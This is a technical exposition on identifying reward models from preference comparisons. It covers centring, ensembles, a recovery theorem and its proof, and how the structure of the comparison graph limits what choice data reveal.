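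Developers who need an absolute standard have to collect a different kind of data. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that models trained on labels for individual responses, such as whether a summary is factually accurate, do not have this ambiguity. This matters for dataset filtering, which often compares responses to different prompts. NVIDIA's documentation page *Reward Models* recommends reward scores for filtering, and the models it lists score qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. Developers can apply one threshold to such scores across prompts if the scores come from ratings on a fixed scale, but not if they come only from choices between responses to the same prompt.

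### Combining several reward models

The level also matters when developers combine reward models into an ensemble. Suppose one model scores responses A and B at 2 and 1, and another scores them at 0 and 3. A cautious developer takes the lower of the two scores for each response, which gives 0 for A and 1 for B, so B wins. Adding 10 to both of the second model's scores changes the lower scores to 2 and 1, so A wins, although the difference between A and B is unchanged in each model. Taking the mean avoids this problem, because B's mean score is one point higher than A's both before and after the shift.

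Eisenstein and colleagues say they control the level because medians and minimums across models are meaningless if each model has its own arbitrary constant for every prompt. Subtracting the standard deviation across models, another way to penalise disagreement, has the same problem.

Some disagreements between reward models are not prompt-wise shifts. In their experiments, models with different pretraining seeds (random numbers that set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining data) had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary validation data, but more than half the time they scored different responses highest out of the same 16. A prompt-wise shift cannot change which response scores highest, so centring could not have removed these disagreements.

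### How practitioners centre scores

To fix the level during training, Eisenstein and colleagues add a penalty to the preference loss, equal to a small weight times the average of

$$\big(R(x,a_{\text{chosen}})+R(x,a_{\text{rejected}})\big)^2.$$

For one pair with a gap of $d$, the penalty is zero when the scores are $d/2$ and $-d/2$. If both responses are independent draws from the reference policy, its expected value for a prompt works out to

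$$4\,m_R(x)^2+2\,\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi_0}(R(x,a)).$$

A prompt-wise shift changes only the first term, which is smallest when the mean is zero, so the penalty pushes the model towards the centring defined above. As a side effect, the second term shrinks the gaps between responses, much like the regularisation of a single pair.

The size of this effect depends on the weight. Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, the documentation for a widely used training library, recommends a weight of 0.01, though the library leaves the penalty off by default. Suppose half of the reference policy's responses are good and half are bad, with a true reward gap of 1 between them. With a weight of 0.01 and unlimited data, the best fit has a gap of 0.91. The penalised model no longer has zero excess loss, so the recovery theorem does not apply to it exactly. Subtracting the mean after training avoids this problem.

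The same documentation describes the common practice of subtracting a model's average score. Subtracting a single average over the whole dataset leaves most of the ambiguity in place. For example, if a dataset has two equally common prompts with mean scores of 1.3 and 6.3, subtracting the overall average of 3.8 leaves means of −2.5 and 2.5, which are as far apart as before.

The evidence on how much the penalty helps is thin. Eisenstein and colleagues used it for reward models trained on summaries and on dialogue, then tested the models in ensembles. On summaries, choosing the best of several responses by the mean score of five separately pretrained models beat the starting policy 90% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a typical single model of the same size. But the mean would have ranked the responses identically without centring, so this gain doesn't show that the penalty helped. Some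 of the other ways of combining scores do need a common level, but all gave similar results, and the mean was usually at or near the top.

A better-understood reason for centring is that it reduces noise in reinforcement learning. A simple algorithm samples a response and updates its log-probability in proportion to its reward. Adding a large constant to all rewards does not change the average update, but it makes individual updates much larger. In the running example, the policy equals $\pi_0$ at the first update, and the average update to A's logit (its log-probability before normalisation) is 0.35 with or without centring. The standard deviation of the update from one sampled response is 0.17 with the centred rewards and about 51 with rewards of 102, 101 and 100. It would take about 86,000 samples with the uncentred rewards to estimate the average update as accurately as one sample with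 the centred rewards.

Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change which policy is best, but it can make that policy much harder to find. *Direct Preference Optimization* reports that earlier projects normalised rewards for this reason. Some subtracted the score of a human-written response to the same prompt. Others trained a second network to predict how much to subtract, which can itself be difficult.

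### When ambiguity matters

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, provide a general way to decide whether an ambiguity matters. Let $f(R)$ be everything a learner would observe with unlimited data if the true reward were $R$. For preference data, this is the set of choice probabilities for the slates that people see. Let $g(R)$ be the result that a user wants, such as a policy or a ranking. The data suffice for the task if

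$$f(R')=f(R^\star)\quad\text{implies}\quad g(R')=g(R^\star).$$

Even with unlimited data, a learner may end up with any reward $R'$ that fits the data as well as the true one. The condition requires all of these rewards to give the same result in the task, so it does not matter which one the learner finds. Two rewards that produce the same data but different results are enough to show that the data are insufficient. For example, the rewards 2, 1, 0 and 102, 101, 100 produce the same data but give different results when the task uses a fixed threshold.

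The framework can also be used to compare kinds of data. If people never err, their choices reveal only a ranking, so the rewards 2, 1, 0 and 4, 2, 0 produce the same data. With $\eta=1$ and reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first set tilts the policy to 0.784, 0.173 and 0.042, and the second to 0.919, 0.075 and 0.007. A ranking is therefore enough to find the best response but not the tilted policy. The table assumes that the data cover every pair of responses to each prompt.

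| Task | Multinomial-logit choice probabilities | Ranking only |
|---|---|---|
| Find the best response to a prompt | Enough | Enough |
| Find the KL-tilted policy | Enough | Not enough |
| Compare two policies' average rewards on the same prompts | Enough | Not enough |
| Apply one reward threshold to all prompts | Not enough | Not enough |

Skalse and colleagues also prove that if an object is too ambiguous for a task, so is anything computed from it. Choice probabilities do not determine the level of the reward, so neither does a centred reward, a log ratio of policies or any other quantity computed from those probabilities.

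The framework was developed for decisions made over many steps, where other changes to the reward, such as potential shaping, can also leave the data unchanged. It assumes that the model of choice is correct, including how noisy people's choices are. If the noise level is unknown, the scale of the reward is ambiguous too.

Recovering the reward itself is the most demanding task, because $g(R)$ is then $R$. If every reward is allowed, choice data can never suffice, because prompt-wise shifts leave the choice probabilities unchanged. Allowing only centred rewards rules out these shifts, so recovery can fail only if two different centred rewards give the same choice probabilities on almost every slate.

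## The recovery theorem and its proof

Suppose two centred rewards are bounded and continuous in the response, and the reference policy draws the responses in each slate independently. If the two rewards give the same choice probabilities on almost every slate, they are equal. Kang proves this as a lemma for results about how quickly alignment methods find the best response. The proof is short and uses nothing harder than the variance of a random variable.

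### The statement

For a prompt $x$, write $S_x$ for the support of the reference policy. Let $\mathcal F$ be the model class, and assume the following:

- The class is realisable: it contains the true reward $R^\star$.
- There is a number $B$ such that $|R(x,a)|\le B$ for every reward in the class and every supported response.
- Every reward in the class is centred: $\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}[R(x,a)]=0$ for almost every prompt.
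- For every reward in the class and almost every prompt, $R(x,a)$ is continuous in $a$ on $S_x$.
- Each slate consists of $K\ge2$ independent draws from the reference policy, and people choose from it by the multinomial-logit model with reward $R^\star$.

Write $\mathcal L(R)$ for the expected loss of $R$ on these slates and choices. Then, for every $R$ in $\mathcal F$,

$$\mathcal L(R)=\mathcal L(R^\star)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad R(x,a)=R^\star(x,a)\ \text{ for every } a\in S_x \text{ and almost every } x.$$

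A reward with zero excess loss equals the true reward at every supported response, for almost every prompt. The converse also holds, because rewards that agree on the support give the same choice probabilities. The true reward is therefore the only minimiser of the expected loss, if we count rewards that agree in this sense as the same.

Continuity means that similar responses get similar rewards. This doesn't restrict rewards on strings of text, because the set of strings is discrete and every function on it is continuous. Kang also shows that two common kinds of reward meet the conditions on the class once we centre them. One is a weighted sum of bounded, continuous features, with weights from a closed and bounded set. The other is a neural network with bounded parameters and continuous activations.

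### The proof in five steps

Fix a reward $R$ with zero excess loss. For a given prompt, let

$$h(a)=R(x,a)-R^\star(x,a)$$

be the error of the fitted reward at response $a$. We want to show that $h$ is zero on the whole support.

Step 1: the choice probabilities agree on almost every slate. The excess loss is the average, over prompts and slates, of the KL divergence between the true and the fitted choice probabilities. Call this divergence $D$. It is never negative, so for every whole number $m$,

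$$0=\mathbb E[D]\ \ge\ \tfrac1m\,\Pr\!\big(D\ge\tfrac1m\big).$$

The probability on the right must be zero for each $m$. If $D$ is positive, it exceeds $1/m$ for some $m$, so the probability that $D$ is positive is zero too. So for almost every prompt, the two rewards give the same choice probabilities on almost every slate. This step assumes that people choose by the multinomial-logit model with reward $R^\star$, because that assumption makes the excess loss an average of KL divergences.

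Step 2: the error is the same at the first two responses. Take a slate on which the choice probabilities agree. The odds of the first response against the second also agree, and their logarithms are reward differences:

$$R(x,a_1)-R(x,a_2)=R^\star(x,a_1)-R^\star(x,a_2).$$

Rearranging gives $h(a_1)=h(a_2)$. This step uses the multinomial-logit formula again, together with $K\ge2$.

Step 3: the error is constant. The responses $a_1$ and $a_2$ are independent draws from the same policy, so $\mathbb E[h(a_1)h(a_2)]=(\mathbb E[h(a_1)])^2$. Expanding the square gives

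$$0=\mathbb E\big[(h(a_1)-h(a_2))^2\big]=2\,\mathbb E[h(a_1)^2]-2\,(\mathbb E[h(a_1)])^2=2\,\mathrm{Var}(h(a_1)).$$

A random variable with zero variance is constant with probability one, so there is a number $c$, which may depend on the prompt, such that $h(a)=c$ for almost every response. This argument requires the two responses to be independent. If the second response were always a copy of the first, $h(a_1)=h(a_2)$ would hold for any $h$ and we would learn nothing about $h$. Boundedness ensures that the averages are finite.

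In step 4, we show that the constant $c$ is zero. Both rewards are centred, so they average zero under the reference policy, and so does $h$. Since $h$ is the constant $c$, its average is $c$, which gives $c=0$. Without centring, the proof would determine the reward only up to a prompt-dependent shift.

Step 5 shows that the error is zero at every supported response. Suppose that $h(a_0)\ne0$ for some $a_0$ in the support. By continuity, $h$ is nonzero at all supported responses close enough to $a_0$. By the definition of the support, the reference policy produces a response that close with positive probability, which contradicts step 4. We can skip this step, and the continuity it relies on, when every supported response has positive probability of its own, because a property that holds for almost every response then holds for every supported one.

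To make step 5 hold in general, Kang adds the technical condition that the space of responses is separable, meaning that some countable set of responses comes arbitrarily close to every response. This guarantees that the support has probability one. Text meets the condition because the set of all finite strings over a finite vocabulary is countable.

### The proof on three responses

Take the responses A, B and C again, with true rewards 2, 1 and 0 and reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The centred true rewards are 0.7, −0.3 and −1.3. With slates of two, the reference policy produces the following pairs, in either order:

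| Pair | Probability of the pair | True chance that the first one wins | Gap the fitted reward must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.30 | 0.731 | 1 |
| A and C | 0.20 | 0.881 | 2 |
| B and C | 0.12 | 0.731 | 1 |
| Two copies of one response | 0.38 | 0.500 | No condition |

The excess loss is the sum of the KL divergences for the first three pairs, weighted by their probabilities. All the weights are positive, so the sum is zero only if every divergence is zero. The fitted reward must then predict 0.731, 0.881 and 0.731, which are steps 1 and 2, and so it must have gaps of 1, 2 and 1. Its values are $0.7+c$, $-0.3+c$ and $-1.3+c$ for some $c$, as in step 3. Centring requires

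$$0.5(0.7+c)+0.3(-0.3+c)+0.2(-1.3+c)=0,$$

and the left-hand side equals $c$, so $c=0$.

A wrong reward with values 3, 1 and 0 for A, B and C has mean 1.8, so its centred values are 1.2, −0.8 and −1.8, and the errors $h$ are 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Their variance is 0.25. The error differs by 1 between A and B and between A and C, and is the same at B and C, so the average squared difference over slates is $0.30+0.20=0.5$, twice the variance, as the identity in step 3 requires. This reward ranks the three responses correctly but still has an excess loss of $0.30\times0.083+0.20\times0.041=0.033$.

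### What each premise does

The proof also shows how far we could relax each premise without losing the conclusion.

| Premise | What it does in the proof | What would also do |
|---|---|---|
| Multinomial-logit choices | Turns zero excess loss into equal choice probabilities, and these into equal reward gaps | For pairs, any other known formula in which the chance of winning strictly increases with the gap, with the loss changed to match |
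| Independent draws | Makes the error constant across responses | For finitely many responses, comparisons that link them all, directly or through others |
| Centring | Makes the constant zero | Any rule that picks one reward from each class of prompt-wise shifts |
| Continuity | Extends equality from almost every supported response to every one | Nothing, if every supported response has positive probability |
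| Boundedness | Keeps the averages finite | A finite average reward under the reference policy |
| Realisability | Guarantees that some reward in the class has zero excess loss | No substitute |

For a finite set of items, *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) finds that a centring rule can set any weighted sum of the rewards to zero, as long as the weights do not add up to zero. This works because adding $c$ to every reward changes the weighted sum by $c$ times the total weight. Centring under the reference policy qualifies, since the reference probabilities add up to one. Requiring A and B to have equal rewards does not qualify, because its weights, 1 and −1, add up to zero. That constraint leaves the overall level of the rewards undetermined and forces the difference between A and B to be zero, which may be wrong.

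Kang's version of the theorem assumes that the class is compact: every sequence of rewards in it has a subsequence that converges to a reward in the class, where the distance between two rewards is their largest difference on the support. This proof uses compactness only to bound the rewards. Elsewhere in the paper, compactness ensures that the loss on a finite dataset has a minimum within the class. Together with a further assumption, it ensures that any reward whose top choices are bad enough has an excess loss above a fixed positive level. Compactness also provides one set of prompts, of probability one, on which every reward in the class is centred and continuous. A proof that compares only two rewards doesn't need compactness for this, because we can take such a set for each reward and keep the prompts that are in both.

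The proof does not need bounded rewards, because the true reward's expected loss on a slate is the entropy of a choice among $K$ options, which is at most $\log K$ however large the rewards are. Step 3 can also be proved without variances. Since $h(a_1)=h(a_2)$ for almost every pair, there is a response $b$ such that $h(a_1)=h(b)$ for almost every $a_1$, so $h$ is constant almost everywhere.

The further assumption, a best-response margin, requires that for each prompt the best supported response beat every other supported response by at least some fixed amount. Kang needs it for the results on speed but not for the recovery theorem. The theorem's proof does not involve identifying the best response, so it still works when two responses tie for first place, as with true rewards of 1, 1 and 0.

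Slates larger than two do not identify anything more about the reward. The condition $h(a_1)=h(a_2)$ involves only the first two responses, so slates of two already determine every reward gap within the support. Larger slates can still reduce the number of records a developer needs. In the example, A and C appear together in 20% of slates of two but in 39% of slates of three, so the same number of slates provides more data on the gap between their rewards.

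### What the theorem leaves open

Suppose there is a fourth response, D, that the reference policy never produces. One reward scores D at 50 and another scores it at −50, while both are correct on A, B and C. They have the same expected loss, and both are centred, since D has no weight in the average. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes the same limit for Bradley-Terry and direct preference optimisation, which identify reward differences only on the comparisons that the data cover. The error at D does not affect the KL-tilted policy, which also gives D a probability of zero. It does matter if a developer uses the reward to score responses from a different model that produces D.

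The theorem also allows the fitted reward to be wrong on any set of prompts that has probability zero under the training distribution. If the training prompts are all in English and the deployed system also receives prompts in Finnish, a reward with zero excess loss could be wrong on every Finnish prompt. A network may well carry over what it learned from the English prompts, but that depends on the network, since the theorem assumes nothing about how rewards vary from prompt to prompt. If the rewards were also continuous in the prompt, and the support were the same for all prompts, a version of step 5 would extend the conclusion to every prompt that has training prompts arbitrarily close to it.

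If the true reward lies outside the class, the theorem does not apply, because no reward in the class has zero excess loss. Suppose that a reward model must give B and C the same score. In the running example, the best such model puts A ahead of both by 1.33, which lies between the true gaps of 1 and 2. Its centred rewards are 0.67, −0.67 and −0.67 instead of 0.7, −0.3 and −1.3, and its excess loss is 0.022. A developer who does not know the floor could easily mistake this model's loss for that of a perfect fit.

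The theorem also recovers the reward as a function, not the parameters that produce it. Suppose a linear reward uses two features, and the first is always twice the second. The weights 1 and 0 then give exactly the same reward as the weights 0 and 2, so no choice data could distinguish them. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) does need the weights, so it adds an assumption. When the reference policy can produce every response, this assumption amounts to requiring that the differences between the features of responses to the same prompt span the whole feature space. A neural network's weights are never unique, since swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves every output unchanged, but this makes no difference to a developer who only uses the scores.

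### The classical result for a fixed set of items

Statisticians had a similar result long before reward models, for a fixed, finite set of items such as chess players. Each item has its own adjustable utility, as that literature calls the reward, and the comparison graph joins two items if they have been compared. Han, Luo and Xu (2026) summarise the theory in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, and fix the additive constant by requiring the utilities to sum to zero. With a fixed number of items, the estimates converge to the true utilities if the graph is connected and the number of comparisons along every edge grows without limit.

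A connected graph is enough because each edge determines the utility gap between two items, and adding the gaps along a path gives the gap between the items at its ends. In the recovery theorem, independent draws supply the edges. Two supported responses $a$ and $b$ each have positive probability, so they appear together in a slate of two with positive probability $2\pi_0(a\mid x)\pi_0(b\mid x)$. Every pair of supported responses therefore has an edge, and for finitely many responses the theorem is the classical result applied to a complete graph, one prompt at a time.

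The theorem also covers a continuum of responses. In that case, any particular pair of responses has zero probability of being compared, so there are no edges from which to build a path. The proof instead uses the variance calculation in step 3, then extends the result to the remaining responses by continuity.

The classical theory is more informative about finite datasets. Bong and Rinaldo (2021) point out in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* that a connected graph does not guarantee that a best fit to a given sample exists; the outcomes must meet Ford's condition. Han and colleagues show that as the number of items $n$ grows, the largest error in any utility gap tends to zero if the true utilities stay within a fixed range, each pair is compared with probability at least $p$, and $np$ grows faster than $(\log n)^2$. Since $np$ is roughly the smallest number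 of other items an item can expect to be compared with, that number must grow too. But a typical response in a preference dataset is compared only once. The recovery theorem avoids this difficulty only because it assumes zero excess loss on the whole population, without addressing how a developer could achieve it.

*Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same theory. The best Bradley-Terry fit is not always unique, so the loss used in direct preference optimisation may have several minimisers, only one of which has the required relation to the true reward. This can happen with a finite dataset, or when the comparisons leave some responses unconnected. The theorem's premises rule it out for the expected loss, at least on the support.

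*Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the preference loss has exactly one minimiser in a setting close to the example above, with finitely many actions, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a policy that has a separate adjustable log-probability for each action. The minimiser is unique because the loss is strictly convex in this setting. It is the optimal policy for a version of reinforcement learning that rewards randomness. As in direct preference optimisation, no separate centring is necessary.

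### Recovering choice probabilities only

Pukdee and colleagues ask for much less and conclude less. They allow any distribution over prompts and compared pairs. A developer might pair a model's responses with human ones, or always compare a response with its own revision. If some reward in the class reproduces the true choice probabilities $P^\star$, the excess loss is again an average KL divergence, now taken over whichever pairs the data contain. Their corollary is that every reward with the lowest expected loss satisfies

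$$P_R(a\text{ beats }b\mid x)=P^\star(a\text{ beats }b\mid x)\quad\text{for almost every compared pair.}$$

This is step 1 of the proof above, applied to pairs. It doesn't require independent draws, centring or continuity, because it only establishes the choice probabilities for pairs that people compare. Step 2 turns these probabilities into reward gaps, but only for the same pairs. If people compare A only with B and C only with D, the reward gap between A and C can be anything.

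In the same paper, Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry model fits whenever the winning and losing responses are independent given the prompt. This condition differs from the theorem's, which requires the responses to be independent before anyone chooses between them. Even when they are, the choice usually makes the winner and loser dependent. Suppose a policy writes A and B with probability 0.5 each, and A's reward is higher by 1. The winner is A in 61.6% of slates and the loser is A in 38.4%. If winner and loser were independent, both would be A in 23.7% of slates, but both are A in 25%.

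Mohri and Zhong state the conclusion more strongly, writing that under the Bradley-Terry model with a realisable class, the optimal scoring function "is simply the true reward function". Their derivation uses the log-odds formula, which determines only the differences between rewards. The conclusion is therefore literally true only if a rule such as centring sets the level of the rewards and the comparisons reach every response of interest.

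With finitely many responses, the theorem follows from the corollary because the responses are drawn independently. Every pair of supported responses is then a compared pair, so the corollary gives all the reward gaps, and centring gives the level. Kang proves a related result without assuming a reward. There, a preference model can give each pair of responses any win probability, so A may usually beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. If two such models agree on almost every pair drawn from the reference policy, they agree on every pair of supported responses. This coverage comes from the independent draws, and the multinomial-logit model is used only afterwards, to recover a reward from the win probabilities.

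## Which responses must be compared with which

The recovery theorem relies on independent draws, which put every supported response in the data and let any two of them appear together. The loss does not constrain the reward of a response that never appears. Even if every response appears thousands of times, a reward can predict every choice perfectly and still rank the responses wrongly when some of them never appear in the same slate.

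### One free constant for each connected group

For a single prompt with finitely many responses, a connected component of the comparison graph is a group of responses that are all linked by edges, directly or through other responses in the group, with no edge leading out of the group.

Zero excess loss determines the reward gaps within each component but not between components. Every slate lies inside one component, so adding a constant to all the rewards in that component changes no choice probability. A reward with zero excess loss can therefore differ from the true one by a separate constant for each component. Centring adds one equation, so the number of free constants is one less than the number of components.

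Suppose that A, B, C and D have true rewards 3, 2, 1 and 0, and that the reference policy produces each with probability 0.25. People compare only A with B and C with D. Subtracting 1.5 from the first two rewards and adding 1.5 to the others gives a rival reward that is also centred:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred true reward | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Rival reward | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
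| Tilted policy from the true reward, $\eta=1$ | 0.644 | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.032 |
| Tilted policy from the rival, $\eta=1$ | 0.197 | 0.072 | 0.534 | 0.197 |

Both rewards give A a 73% chance against B, and C a 73% chance against D, so more choices within these pairs could never distinguish them. They differ on A against C, where the true reward gives A an 88% chance and the rival gives it 27%. If people also compared B with C, the rival would have a positive excess loss, leaving only the true reward.

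One bridging comparison is enough because the Bradley-Terry model is restrictive. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that a table of win probabilities for $n$ items has $n(n-1)/2$ free entries, but the model has only $n-1$ free parameters. With 16 responses, 15 suitably chosen pairs determine the win probabilities for the other 105. Ranking tennis players from distant eras relies on the same kind of inference. Fang and colleagues show that the comparison graph for professional tennis forms clusters by period, so these rankings depend on chains of opponents whose careers overlapped.

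Larger slates build these links faster. A slate of $K$ responses links all its members, and any two slates that share a response are also linked. Each slate can join at most $K$ components into one, reducing the number of components by at most $K-1$. Linking 16 responses therefore takes at least 15 pairs, but as few as five slates of four.

### Why appearing in the data is not enough

The theorem's other premises are not enough when links between responses are missing. Let the responses to a prompt be the numbers from 0 to 1, with true reward $R^\star(t)=t-0.5$. The developer draws $t$ uniformly and always pairs it with whichever of $t+0.5$ and $t-0.5$ lies in the interval. Every response can appear, and the response in each position of the slate is uniformly distributed, as it would be with independent draws.

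Now consider the rival reward

$$R(t)=t-0.5+\sin(4\pi t).$$

Moving $t$ by 0.5 changes $4\pi t$ by $2\pi$, so the sine has the same value at both responses in every slate and cancels from every reward gap. The rival therefore has zero excess loss. It is also bounded and continuous, and it is centred because it averages zero over the interval, so it satisfies every condition the theorem places on the reward itself.

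But the rival ranks a response near 0.63 highest, when the best response is 1. In a comparison of 7/8 with 5/8, 7/8 would have a 56% chance of being preferred under the true reward and a 15% chance under the rival. Doubling or tripling the rival's sine term would make the errors larger without changing any choice probability between responses half a unit apart.

In this design, the comparisons split the interval into infinitely many pairs, each with its own free constant. Continuity requires neighbouring pairs to have similar constants, but the constants can still vary along the interval.

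Independent draws rule this out. Under the half-unit rule, the average squared difference between the errors at two responses is zero. With independent draws it would be 1, twice the sine's variance of 0.5, so the excess loss would be positive.

There is also a geometric explanation. If the draws are independent, the probability that a slate has its first response near one supported response and its second near another is the product of two positive numbers, however small the neighbourhoods. Slates therefore occur arbitrarily close to every pair of supported responses, and continuity extends the equality of errors to the pair itself. Under the half-unit rule, by contrast, no slate pairs a response near 0.1 with one near 0.3.

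The argument doesn't require the responses in every slate to be drawn independently. If they were drawn independently in one slate in ten and the rest followed the half-unit rule, zero excess loss would still imply that the error is constant. Comparing each response with all those within 0.1 of it would also be enough, since a chain of these comparisons can connect one end of the interval to the other.

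A similar problem can arise with text if a developer generates many responses to a prompt and has people compare each one only with an edited copy of itself. These choices show how much each edit helped, but not which original response was best.

### Weak links

A graph can be connected and still depend on a few rare comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues measure this with a connectivity degree. Take two rewards from the model class and let $h$ be their difference. The connectivity degree is the smallest possible value of

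$$\frac{\mathbb E_{\text{compared pairs}}\big[(h(x,a)-h(x,b))^2\big]}{\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_a(h(x,a))\big]},$$

where the variance is over the responses on which the developer will test the reward. The numerator measures how much the two rewards disagree about the gaps that people compare, and the denominator how much they disagree overall. If some pair of rewards makes the ratio zero, the comparisons cannot tell them apart, even though they differ by more than a prompt-wise shift.

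The half-unit rule has a connectivity degree of zero if the class contains both the true reward and the rival. Drawing both responses independently and uniformly from the interval gives a degree of exactly 2, by the variance identity. Comparing only responses within 0.1 of each other gives a degree of at most 0.04 if the class allows an error that rises steadily from one end of the interval to the other, because such an error hardly changes the difference in reward between the responses being compared.

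For a finite set of responses tested uniformly, Pukdee and colleagues prove that the connectivity degree is the number of responses times the Fiedler value of the comparison graph. This is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian, the matrix $L$ for which $h^\top L h$ is the average squared difference of $h$ over compared pairs. Applied to four responses, the formula gives:

| Which pairs people compare | Connectivity degree |
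|---|---|
| All six, equally often | 2.67 |
| A with each of B, C and D, equally often | 1.33 |
| A–B, B–C and C–D, equally often | 0.78 |
| A–B and C–D in 49.5% of slates each, B–C in 1% | 0.04 |
| A–B and C–D only | 0 |

With zero excess loss, every row except the last gives full recovery. With a finite dataset, the rows differ a great deal because the bound on the estimation error is inversely proportional to the connectivity degree.

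Pukdee and colleagues tested the measure on synthetic data with 16 items and small neural networks. They varied how the data-generating process picked the rejected response, from strongly favouring poor responses to strongly favouring good ones. The estimated connectivity degree was about 4 when the process slightly favoured poor responses and fell to 0.03 and 0.006 at the two extremes. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. When the researchers tuned the choice of rejected responses to raise connectivity, accuracy improved only if the true reward gaps were already large, because with small gaps the preferences were too noisy for higher connectivity to help.

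Even a sensible way of choosing responses, such as best-of-$N$ sampling, can weaken the links between them. A larger $N$ moves the chosen responses towards the top of the reward distribution. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) finds that this makes each comparison more informative, because the gaps in reward are wider, but narrows the range of responses compared and leaves too few comparisons in the middle of the distribution. The paper recommends a large $N$ when labels are scarce and often a smaller one when they are cheap.

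The selection also changes the reward that a perfect fit recovers. The learned reward keeps the true ranking, but the gap it assigns between two responses grows with the share of the base distribution whose reward lies between theirs. That is enough for a developer who needs only the ranking, but not for one who plans to tilt a policy with the learned reward.

### One pair per prompt

Preference datasets for language models often contain only one pair of responses per prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* notes that $N$ responses then provide only $N/2$ comparisons, while estimating a separate score for each response takes at least on the order of $N\log N$. A dataset with 200,000 responses would have 100,000 comparisons but need about 2.4 million, ignoring constants.

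Whether such a dataset satisfies the coverage premise depends on how the pairs were chosen. If the reference policy drew both responses independently, the population of slates contains every supported pair. The theorem applies to that population, of which the dataset is a very small sample. If instead the developer keeps asking new people about the same 100,000 pairs, those pairs are the whole population, and each prompt has a single edge. More labels then give a more precise estimate of the reward gap within each pair, but no information about a third response.

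In practice, either kind of dataset relies on generalisation across prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* treats reward modelling as regression on a known embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt and response. A suitable network's predicted choice probabilities converge to the true ones if the true probabilities vary smoothly enough with the embedding and training gets close enough to the best fit. This argument relies on an assumption about which responses resemble one another instead of on links in a comparison graph.

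That argument doesn't require both responses to answer the same prompt, and the paper proposes comparisons across prompts. These would also reduce the ambiguity that centring was meant to handle. If people choose between responses to different prompts by the same formula, their choices determine the difference in reward level between those prompts. With enough comparisons linking the prompts, only a single constant for the whole dataset remains undetermined. This works only if people can make sense of such comparisons, and it is hard to say, for example, whether a good proof is better than a good condolence letter.

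Kaufmann and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which a dataset compares poems with poems and code with code, but never poems with code. Such a dataset gives no basis for comparing the reward of a poem with that of a program. The reward model still assigns a number to each, so when a prompt could reasonably be answered with either, its preference between them may come entirely from how it extrapolates.

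### When the reward is linear

Linear rewards show exactly how much a restriction on the model class can contribute. Suppose the reward is $R(x,a)=w\cdot\phi(x,a)$, where $\phi$ is a fixed list of $d$ features and $w$ holds their weights. The reward gap between two responses depends only on the difference between their features:

$$R(x,a)-R(x,b)=w\cdot\big(\phi(x,a)-\phi(x,b)\big).$$

Two weight vectors $w$ and $w'$ give the same choice probabilities on almost every slate if and only if $w-w'$ is perpendicular to almost every feature difference in the data. To test this, average the products of the differences:

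$$\Sigma=\mathbb E\Big[\big(\phi(x,a)-\phi(x,b)\big)\big(\phi(x,a)-\phi(x,b)\big)^\top\Big].$$

The average squared difference between the reward gaps under $w$ and $w'$ is $(w-w')^\top\Sigma\,(w-w')$. It is positive for every $w'\neq w$ exactly when $\Sigma$ is invertible, that is, when the feature differences span all $d$ dimensions. In that case, the choices determine the weights and therefore every reward gap.

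Zhu, Jordan and Jiao analysed this setting in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023). Their bound measures the error in the weights using the same matrix, so an error in a direction that no comparison reveals counts as zero. Pukdee and colleagues extend the idea to a separate test distribution. For linear rewards, their connectivity degree is the smallest ratio, over all directions, of the feature's variation in the training comparisons to its variation in the test data.

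Suppose the features are accuracy and length in hundreds of words, with true weights of 2 and 0.5. On one prompt, people compare two responses that differ by 1 in accuracy and have the same length. The reward gap is 2, so the weight on accuracy is 2. On another prompt, the responses differ by 1 in accuracy and 2 in length. The gap is 3, and accuracy accounts for 2 of it, so the weight on length is 0.5. These two comparisons determine the reward gap between any two responses to any prompt.

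If the more accurate response is always longer in that same proportion, every feature difference is a multiple of $(1,2)$, and the choices determine only that $w_1+2w_2=3$. The weights $(2,0.5)$, $(3,0)$ and $(0,1.5)$ all fit the choices perfectly, though the last set rewards only length. If one response is more accurate than another by 1 but 200 words shorter, the true weights $(2,0.5)$ score it 1 higher, while $(0,1.5)$ scores it 3 lower.

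The linear assumption makes it possible to infer rewards that the data alone could not determine. Because the weights are the same for every prompt, a comparison on one prompt can determine reward gaps on another. The assumption also supplies links between responses that people never compare, and it determines the rewards of responses outside the support, which the recovery theorem does not cover. These inferences fail if greater length makes essays better but factual answers worse, and a perfect fit to the two training pairs above would not reveal the failure.

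Under the half-unit rule, the same data can determine the reward in one class but not in another. If the only feature is $t$, the feature differences are 0.5 and −0.5, which span the single dimension, so the comparisons recover the slope exactly. If $\sin(4\pi t)$ is added as a second feature, its difference is zero in every slate, so the comparisons don't constrain its weight.

Adding a separate adjustable reward for each response to the linear part can also undo the benefit. Fang and colleagues note that in such mixed models, an item's own reward absorbs the effect of its fixed properties, so the shared weights can be determined only for features that vary from one comparison to another.

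Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's analysis assumes that the true reward belongs to the linear class. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that such assumptions often fail in practice, especially when the reward model is much smaller than the policy. They cite a pipeline with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and a 175-billion-parameter policy.

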